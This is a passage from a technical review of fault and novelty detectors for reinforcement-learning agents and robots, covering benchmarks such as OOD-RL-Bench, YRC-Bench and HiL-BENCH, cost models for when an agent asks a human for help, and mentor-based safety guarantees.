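$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Suppose the robot's prediction error normally averages 1 centimetre and the worn wheel raises it to 1.3. With $k = 0.1$, the total grows by about 0.2 per step, so it reaches a threshold of 10 after about 50 steps. CUSUM assumes that the normal average is constant, and it can raise a false alarm when that average changes. If the error averages 1.5 centimetres whenever the robot docks, even with nothing wrong, the total grows by 0.4 per step and crosses the threshold after 25 steps of docking.

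Nasvytis and colleagues apply CUSUM, a running total, to DEXTER's scores and choose the threshold so that 1 percent of clean episodes cross it. But in their pseudocode, the calibration lets the total go below zero, while the live version resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, so the live total reaches higher peaks. If the clean scores are independent and have no trend, the actual false-alarm rate in a long episode is about 2 percent.

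### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 to compare these families on the same faults. They trained one policy to land the simulated lunar lander, fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs, and tested each detector on 20 runs per fault, with nine faults in all. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166. Four of the faults act on the lander while it flies, and the other five are edits made to the recording after the flight.

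PEDM had the highest mean AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, followed by a simple detector based on window statistics at 0.839. Density estimation scored 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720, an autoencoder (which scores inputs by how badly it reconstructs them) 0.705, and the Mahalanobis distance 0.649. CUSUM was at chance, scoring 0.495.

These averages mix very easy faults with very hard ones. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the best AUROC, the share of normal steps it would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95 percent of faulty steps, and its average delay at the threshold it actually used. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

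| Fault | Acts on | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and spread | Recording | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
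| Lagging sensor | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
| Engine repeats old commands | Live lander | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| Every movement too large | Live lander | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
| Movements grow gradually | Live lander | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |
| Movement changes for one action only | Live lander | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |

The near-perfect scores all come from edited recordings. Real sensor noise would also reach the policy and change how it flies, an effect these tests leave out.

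The last row is the most discouraging, since PEDM takes the action into account and this fault changes what one action does. The average delay of 334 steps means PEDM gave no usable warning in any of the 20 runs. The low AUROC is partly due to the labelling, though. Every step after the onset counts as faulty, including steps on which the lander does not fire the affected engine and moves normally. If it fired that engine on 27 percent of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and at chance on the rest would score only 0.635. I think the low AUROC reflects a limit of step-by-step scoring more than a failure of PEDM.

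A fault's strength matters as much as its type. PEDM scored 0.927 when the lander moved 2.2 times as far as it should on every step, but 0.608 when it moved 1.15 times as far.

### Matched-time evaluation

One detector in the benchmark looks for a change in the stability of the agent's movements. It finds a clean stretch of flight that resembles the current one and measures how quickly the two separate, a quantity related to the Lyapunov exponent. Under the usual test, which compares scores after the fault with scores before it in the same run, the detector's mean AUROC was 0.90 and PEDM's was 0.94.

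But the Lyapunov detector's scores also rise late in a normal landing. Mittag and colleagues checked this by labelling the last two thirds of clean runs as faulty. The scores separated this part from the first third with an AUROC of 0.81. In normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.25 standard deviations is enough to produce that figure.

Matched-time evaluation removes the effect by pairing every faulty run with a clean run that starts from the same random seed. The test compares their scores at step 300, so a rise that happens in both runs cancels out. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell to 0.54, barely above chance, and PEDM's fell to 0.87. The AUROCs and false-alarm rates in the table above are matched-time, while the delays come from each detector's own threshold on the faulty runs alone.

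When a fault acts on the live lander, it soon flies a different route from its twin, and flagging the lander's unusual position counts as detecting the fault. This is reasonable for a monitor, which needs to raise an alarm but not diagnose the cause.

The same objection applies to the published results for DEXTER and DEEDEE, which come from before-and-after comparisons. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with imaginary faults on 15 detectors, and 8 of them, including PEDM, distinguished the early parts of clean runs from the late parts. DEXTER did not, so drift probably does not explain its advantage over PEDM.

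A deployed robot's run can't be compared with an identical run without the disturbance. The nearest substitute is to record the average score at each step of normal runs and measure deviations from that average. This works if each stage of the task happens at about the same step in every run. A hospital robot that waits 10 steps for the lift on one trip and 100 on the next would need a separate average for each stage of the trip, such as driving, waiting and docking.

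### Six environments and a simpler winner

The follow-up covers six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Mittag and colleagues wanted to test an idea from physics. A large prediction error may only mean that a movement is hard to predict. If it is equally hard to work out backwards, from the later state to the earlier one, then subtracting one difficulty from the other might leave a cleaner signal. Their detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), learns a forward model $q_f$ and a reverse model $q_r$ and computes

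$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

It then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its clean average for that step and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest mean AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958. PEDM scored 0.917, DEXTER 0.905 and ensemble disagreement 0.864. ACTI's lead was largest on the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. It took 1.7 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for PEDM and about 18,000 for DEXTER.

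The idea from physics did not contribute to the result. A version with only the forward model, and the same averaging and step-by-step correction, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference well within the range expected by chance. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version, and they deserve credit for including a comparison that contradicted their own hypothesis.

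Averaging over 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 at the middle fault strength, and correcting for the normal score at each step added 0.009. PEDM was tested without either change. ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041, so making both changes to PEDM might close much of the gap.

Conditioning on the action added only 0.010, whereas the estimated gain in an early pilot with one policy and before-and-after comparisons was 0.09. The gain is small partly because these policies almost always take the same action in a given state, so the state already implies the action. The gain was much larger for the lagging sensor on the lunar lander, where the version without actions scored 0.52 and ACTI about 0.68. This fault pairs a command to turn with a movement straight ahead. On the fault that changes a single action in Breakout, the two versions scored nearly the same (0.90 and 0.89).

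The 0.958 needs a caveat because Mittag and colleagues dropped the two hardest faults in the first benchmark, the lagging sensor and the fault tied to one action, from four of the six environments each. They chose the strength of each fault without looking at any detector's results, and dropped a fault from an environment if they could not control its strength properly. Only four faults remained in all six environments: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. Of these, only the stuck actuator acts on the live loop between agent and environment. Scores were lower where the harder faults remained. On the lunar lander, ACTI scored 0.805 when every movement was too large and 0.724 when movements grew gradually.

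The delays also look better than they are. ACTI took 11.1 steps on average to raise an alarm and PEDM took 12.5, compared with PEDM's 272 in the first benchmark. This is partly because the lower threshold flags 5 percent of normal steps. Random alarms on 5 percent of steps would also "detect" any fault after about 20 steps. False alarms from a smoothed score come in clusters, so the wait for one would usually be longer, but a delay of 11 steps is still unimpressive.

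### What a conformal guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues state that their detector is guaranteed to catch a share $1-\delta$ of out-of-distribution transitions, for any $\delta$ the user picks. The detector consists of five networks that each compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The user sets the threshold at the $\delta$-quantile of the networks' reconstruction errors in the training environment. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors on a new transition reach this threshold.

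With 1,000 calibration steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the five networks produce 5,000 errors, and the threshold is the 250th smallest. About 95 percent of normal errors are above it. A normal transition therefore sets off the alarm with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent, if the networks' errors are independent, and 95 percent if they always agree. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

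Even this guarantee is incomplete, because the calibration data are all normal and contain no information about the errors a fault will cause. The rate is guaranteed only if faults never make the errors smaller and the five networks agree. A frozen position sensor, which repeats the same reading, might well be easier to reconstruct than real movement.

Whole-trip thresholds set by conformal prediction, like those of Binny and Dixit, guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate if new trips come from the same distribution as the calibration trips. They don't guarantee a detection rate, which has to be measured by experiment.

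The detector did well in experiments. On the lunar lander with changed dynamics, it had an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.648 for PEDM. AUROC combines results across all thresholds, so these figures don't test the guarantee for any particular $\delta$.

### From simulated faults to a real building

PEDM scored 0.648 on the lunar lander in the tests by Prashant and colleagues and 0.874 in OOD-RL-Bench. The two tests used essentially the same simulator but different faults, policies and scoring methods. For example, Prashant and colleagues drew gravity from a range that includes its normal value, so some of their changes may have been slight. If a detector's score varies this much between two tests in one simulator, neither score is a reliable predictor of how well it would work in a hospital.

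The benchmarks also make faults far more common than they are in practice. Matched-time evaluation uses equal numbers of faulty and normal scores. For movements that are too large, PEDM raises false alarms on 17 percent of normal steps when it catches 95 percent of faulty ones. At those rates, if 1 percent of a robot's steps were faulty, only about 5 percent of the alarms would be correct.

Mittag and colleagues also note that their simulated faults begin at a fixed moment and come one at a time, and that the simulations contain no real sensor noise or worn hardware. They warn that researchers may now tune new detectors to the published faults, and recommend testing on kinds of fault the developers have not seen.

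Simulated faults are better evidence about detectors' blind spots than about their ranking. A detector that scores single states will miss a lagging sensor in any building where the delayed readings look normal, because a single state doesn't show the delay. The ranking, however, changed from fault to fault even within the lunar lander environment.

The hospital can measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor silently for a few weeks of normal trips. The detection rate is harder to measure, because real faults are rare and nobody knows in advance what they will be. Engineers can stage some faults under supervision by delaying the position signal, loading the robot with extra weight or waxing a stretch of floor. The resulting detection rate applies to those faults in that building, and to other faults only to the extent that they resemble the staged ones.

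## What an agent should do after an alarm

An alarm prevents an accident only if the robot responds to it. The robot has four main options: stop, hand control to a backup controller, slow down, or ask a person or a more capable system for help. Each is safe only under certain conditions, and a response that suits a hospital robot may be dangerous for a car in traffic.

### Four responses and what each one needs

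Stopping is safe if the agent is in a safe place and will stay safe while it does nothing. The delivery robot can safely stop in an empty corridor, but not in the doorway of an operating theatre, because porters may need to rush a bed through it. A car can't safely stop in the middle lane of a motorway either, because the drivers behind expect it to keep moving. The brakes also have to work. If the robot raised the alarm because of fresh wax on the floor, it will slide further than usual when it brakes.

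A backup controller can do more, such as steering the car to the hard shoulder and parking it there. It has to be safe starting from the state in which it takes over, even if it has never been in that state before. For example, the hospital's old controller is reliable in the east and south corridors but has never operated in the north corridor. The backup also can't depend on the part that has failed, so a smudged camera lens rules out any backup that steers by the same camera. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) mentions a design whose inventors argued that only the recovery system needs certification, not the learned policy. That seems too generous, because a late alarm can leave the recovery system in a state from which no controller could recover.

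The backup can be learned. The method in *Sero* retrains an agent to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. This works only if there is a way back. For example, a robot that can't climb stairs can return from a basement by lift, but it can't return if it has fallen down a staircase and there is no lift.

Slowing down helps if lower speed reduces the danger. If the robot's stopping distance at $v$ metres per second is $0.4v^2$ metres, halving its speed from 1 metre per second cuts the distance from 40 centimetres to 10. But a slow robot is no safer from a bed rolling towards it, and a car crawling along a motorway creates a new danger. Some machines, such as aeroplanes, need speed to stay under control.

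Asking for help works if the helper can handle the situation better than the agent, has enough information to see what is wrong, and can respond in time. The agent must also stay safe until the answer arrives, so it usually has to combine asking with one of the other responses. A robot in a corridor can stop and wait ten minutes, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving while it waits.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

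Let $p$ be the probability that the agent, acting alone, will make an error that costs $c_e$. Let $c_h$ be the cost of asking, including the delay, and $q$ the probability that help arrives in time. If timely help always prevents the error, the expected costs are

$$\text{acting: } p\,c_e, \qquad\qquad \text{asking: } c_h + (1-q)\,p\,c_e.$$

Asking is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_h}{q\,c_e}.$$

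The table applies this rule to the delivery robot, with costs in minutes of staff time.

| Situation | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Chance that help is in time | Ask if $p$ is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parked, possible stairs ahead | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Parked, might knock over a tray | 20 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Rolling towards possible stairs | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Rolling, nearest porter far away | 1,000 | 5 | 0.004 | Never |

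In the last row the formula gives 125 percent, so asking is never worthwhile, however likely the accident is. The robot needs a response it can carry out alone, such as braking.

Helpers also make mistakes. If an error still happens with probability $p_h$ when help arrives in time, the threshold for asking rises to $p_h + c_h/(q\,c_e)$. If the porter is wrong once in 500 times, the parked robot should ask for help when its probability of error is above 0.7 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

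Suppose a car is 90 metres from an obstacle and the time a human driver needs to take over follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car has 3 seconds, so the chance $q$ that the driver takes over in time is $1-e^{-3/5} = 0.45$. At 15 metres per second, it has 6 seconds and $q$ is 0.70. Slowing down makes asking for help more useful, even if the car cannot identify the obstacle.

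The time left also determines whether to ask at the first hint of trouble or wait for better evidence. Suppose the risk of a 1,000-minute accident is 2 percent and the chance that help would be in time is 0.9. Asking now saves $0.02 \times 0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 5 = 13$ minutes on average. If the robot drives on for three steps, the new evidence has a 10 percent chance of raising the risk to 20 percent, and otherwise the risk drops to zero. But by then the chance of timely help has fallen to 0.3. Waiting therefore saves only $0.1 \times (0.2 \times 0.3 \times 1{,}000 - 5) = 5.5$ minutes on average, so the robot should ask at once. If it can gather the same evidence while creeping forward, so that the chance of timely help stays at 0.9, waiting saves 17.5 minutes and is the better choice.

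A monitor produces a score, but the rule requires a probability. To convert the score, engineers have to know how often situations with that score led to an accident, and a well-run hospital has few accidents to learn from. Somebody also has to judge how bad an error would be.

Frequent false alarms can also make asking less useful. Even if only 5 percent of alarms precede a 1,000-minute accident, each answered alarm saves 50 minutes on average and takes 5. But Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to disregard alerts. If porters come to react in time to only one alarm in ten, $q$ falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 5 percent, and asking just breaks even.

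### Does detection make the whole system safer?

Haider and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each version without retraining the policy. They counted the episodes with a dangerous drop, meaning the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

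In one comparison, three detectors looked good by the usual measure, which counts every step in a changed environment as anomalous. One measured the distance to the nearest familiar state (average AUROC 0.90), one predicted several steps ahead with a recurrent network (0.89), and PEDM compared a dynamics model's predictions with what happened (0.90).

Haider and colleagues then tested whether the alarms came early enough to be useful. They replayed each episode that had a drop, freezing the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until freezing prevented it. The latest moment at which freezing worked was on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came by that moment, and as false if the episode had no drop. The table shows the results for PEDM, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores.

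| Change | Drops in 100 episodes | Preventable by freezing | Drops with an alarm in time | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box slides at 25 cm per second | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

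Averaged over the five changes, PEDM caught 65 percent of drops in time and raised an alarm in 81 percent of harmless episodes. The other two detectors caught 52 and 55 percent of drops, with false-alarm rates of 85 and 84 percent. No detector was best on every change. The simple distance measure caught 92 percent of drops when the box started near the edge, but only 10 percent with the heavy box, whose weight doesn't show until the arm tries to lift it.

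The percentages correspond to timely alarms for 122 of the 198 drops. Of the other 76, freezing could have prevented 29 that PEDM missed, but it could not have prevented the remaining 47. A better fallback might therefore have helped more than a perfect detector. Most of those 47 drops involved the sliding box, which presumably keeps sliding towards the edge while the arm does nothing. A fallback that caught the box might have prevented some of them.

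The false alarms all came from changed environments, where the detector often correctly flagged a situation that was unfamiliar but not dangerous. The same step could therefore count as a correct detection in the AUROC test and a false alarm here. The threshold may also contribute, because even a 1 percent false-alarm rate per step adds up over an episode.

Over the five changes, freezing the arm at every alarm would have prevented up to 122 drops and interrupted about 227 harmless episodes. Such a monitor is therefore worth having if a drop is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary stop. That threshold would be higher in real use, because the monitor would also interrupt normal operation. The count of prevented drops assumes that freezing earlier than the latest safe moment is also safe, which is not guaranteed when the box is moving.

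### Asking for help when the goal is wrong

The CoinRun agent that runs past the moved coin is a hard case for any of these responses because it moves competently throughout. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent could avoid this mistake by asking for help. The helper was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. When asked, it chose the first agent's action for that step. The researchers ran 1,000 levels with each method of deciding when to ask, and compared methods that asked equally often.

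The first five methods tested had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five did better than never asking but worse than asking at random moments, with no significant difference among the five. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

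Random requests come throughout the level, so some come early enough to matter. If the agent asks for help at 10 percent of steps, there is a 65 percent chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) that the helper chooses at least one of the ten moves before the coin. A request at the wall comes too late to change any of those moves.

Trinh and colleagues next used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to one point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It barely beat the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin occupies so few pixels. It did about as well as asking at random when applied to the agent's internal features, and its requests showed no relation to the coin's appearance.

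Two policies for asking for help were trained directly on levels with moved coins to find out how much asking could improve, though a real deployment would not allow this training. Both did far better than every other method and even beat the helper playing alone, so the best combination used the strengths of both agents. The policy given the raw image asked at 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked at 6.1 percent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

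Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so a monitor that reads only those features can't detect that the coin has moved. For the hospital, this is a reason to give a monitor direct access to the camera images. The result comes from one game and one training algorithm, and other agents may represent more of their input.

### From one game to many environments

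In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), pairs the agent with an expert it never encountered in training. At each step the agent either acts or lets the expert act, and the benchmark deducts a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per action for each step the expert controls. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always defers to the expert gets a total reward of about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of $\alpha$.

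The agent has to choose its threshold without access to the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a deliberately weak agent, use the fully trained agent in place of the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. A method tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No signal was consistently best, and even the most successful methods came first in only three environments. Asking at random with a well-chosen frequency again worked surprisingly well. Simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result. This is weak evidence about novelty detection in general, since Danesh and colleagues tested only one detector, with its default settings. Their appendix also states the detector's rule backwards, with the agent asking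 when the anomaly score is low. This is either a writing error or a serious flaw in the experiment.

As in CoinRun, they estimated the best possible result by training a policy on the test tasks, with the expert present, to decide when to ask. Simple signals came close to that result in a grid world with a key and a door, another with lava, and a climbing game, but fell well short on the robot-arm tasks. In one packing task, even the weakest specially trained policy scored 0.83, while the best practical method scored 0.73. On the other four tasks, the specially trained policies scored higher than the best practical method by at least 21 to 40 percent, depending on the task.

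Poor thresholds explain little of this gap. When Danesh and colleagues chose each threshold using the real test conditions, scores barely improved in most environments. Replacing the threshold rule with a trained network gave large gains in 10 of 19 environments. Comparing one number with one threshold seems too simple to capture when help is useful. In 15 environments, the specially trained policies did best with raw observations as input, which fits the finding that an agent's own features can leave out important information.

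Coding agents built on language models have a similar weakness. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on programming and database tasks in which missing, ambiguous or contradictory information became apparent only during the work. The leading models of April 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when given full information, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask for it. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and did not detect the gap, while others detected their uncertainty but still made errors.

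The benchmark scores questions by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about). An agent that asks 20 questions to cover four gaps has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. Agents therefore seem able to learn when to ask, at least when the training tasks contain gaps of the right kind.

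### Planning for the worst plausible world

The experiments do not show whether any agent could be guaranteed to avoid a disaster its designers never thought of. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove such a guarantee for an idealised agent with a mentor.

The agent keeps a list of possible world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.90 to a clear north corridor, 0.07 to stairs and 0.03 to a locked door. With $\beta = 0.85$ it considers only the clear corridor and may go north. With $\beta = 0.95$ it also considers the stairs and avoids the corridor.

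To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot falling down the stairs. With probability at least

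$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world $\mu$. The proof uses an altered world, $\mu_E$, that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards, much like MOReL's HALT state. The constant $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict every observation equally well, so this ratio never changes. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ always stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

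The theorem's main attraction is that the designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But $\beta$ may have to be extremely high. If $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, then $\beta = 0.95$ gives no guarantee, and limiting the risk to 1 percent requires $\beta = 0.99999$. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it raises the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

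Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They assume that the agent's candidates include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The event must also be simple enough for the candidate world models to detect.

The biggest objection is that nobody can run this agent except with very simple sets of models. The theorems also put no limit on how long the agent will keep deferring, and the protection covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once lets the robot roll into a patient, a second collision is no longer unprecedented. The mentor therefore has to be safe, though not necessarily good at spotting danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognise that a plan leads to disaster, yet never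 cause that disaster when choosing the actions.

### Learning from a mentor without a second chance

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is now the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$. The agent maximises the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. With a 99.9 percent chance of survival at each step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37 percent. Ordinary learning guarantees are therefore too weak, because they ensure that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero but allow the total number of mistakes to keep growing.

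The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking what the mentor would do. It can reuse an answer because of an assumption called local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With $L = 0.01$ per metre, copying what the mentor did 10 centimetres away changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points.

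Even this is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid it. They get around this result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. For example, an agent might know that the mentor turns back whenever a ramp is steeper than some fixed angle, but not know the angle. An adversary could still fool it by always choosing a slope between the steepest one known to be safe and the gentlest one known to be dangerous. If the slopes are partly random, so that they can't all fall in that shrinking gap, the agent can learn the rule. For such cases Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra risk compared with the mentor, summed over the whole run, approaches zero as the run gets longer, as does the share of steps at which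 it asks.

The weak point is how the distance between situations is measured. The top of a staircase can look much like an ordinary corridor on camera, and $L$ would then have to be so large that the guarantee would be of little use. The algorithm must also be given information about what kind of policy the mentor follows.

Another limitation is that the formula compares the agent with the mentor only in situations that the agent actually encounters. If the robot's earlier choices lead it into a wing where even the mentor would be in danger, that danger counts equally against both. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the robot is as safe as if the mentor had driven from the start.

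Both theories also assume that the mentor can choose the action in the same step that the agent asks for help. This is realistic for a robot parked in a corridor. But if a remote operator takes five seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time, so it needs a backup controller that can keep it safe over that distance.
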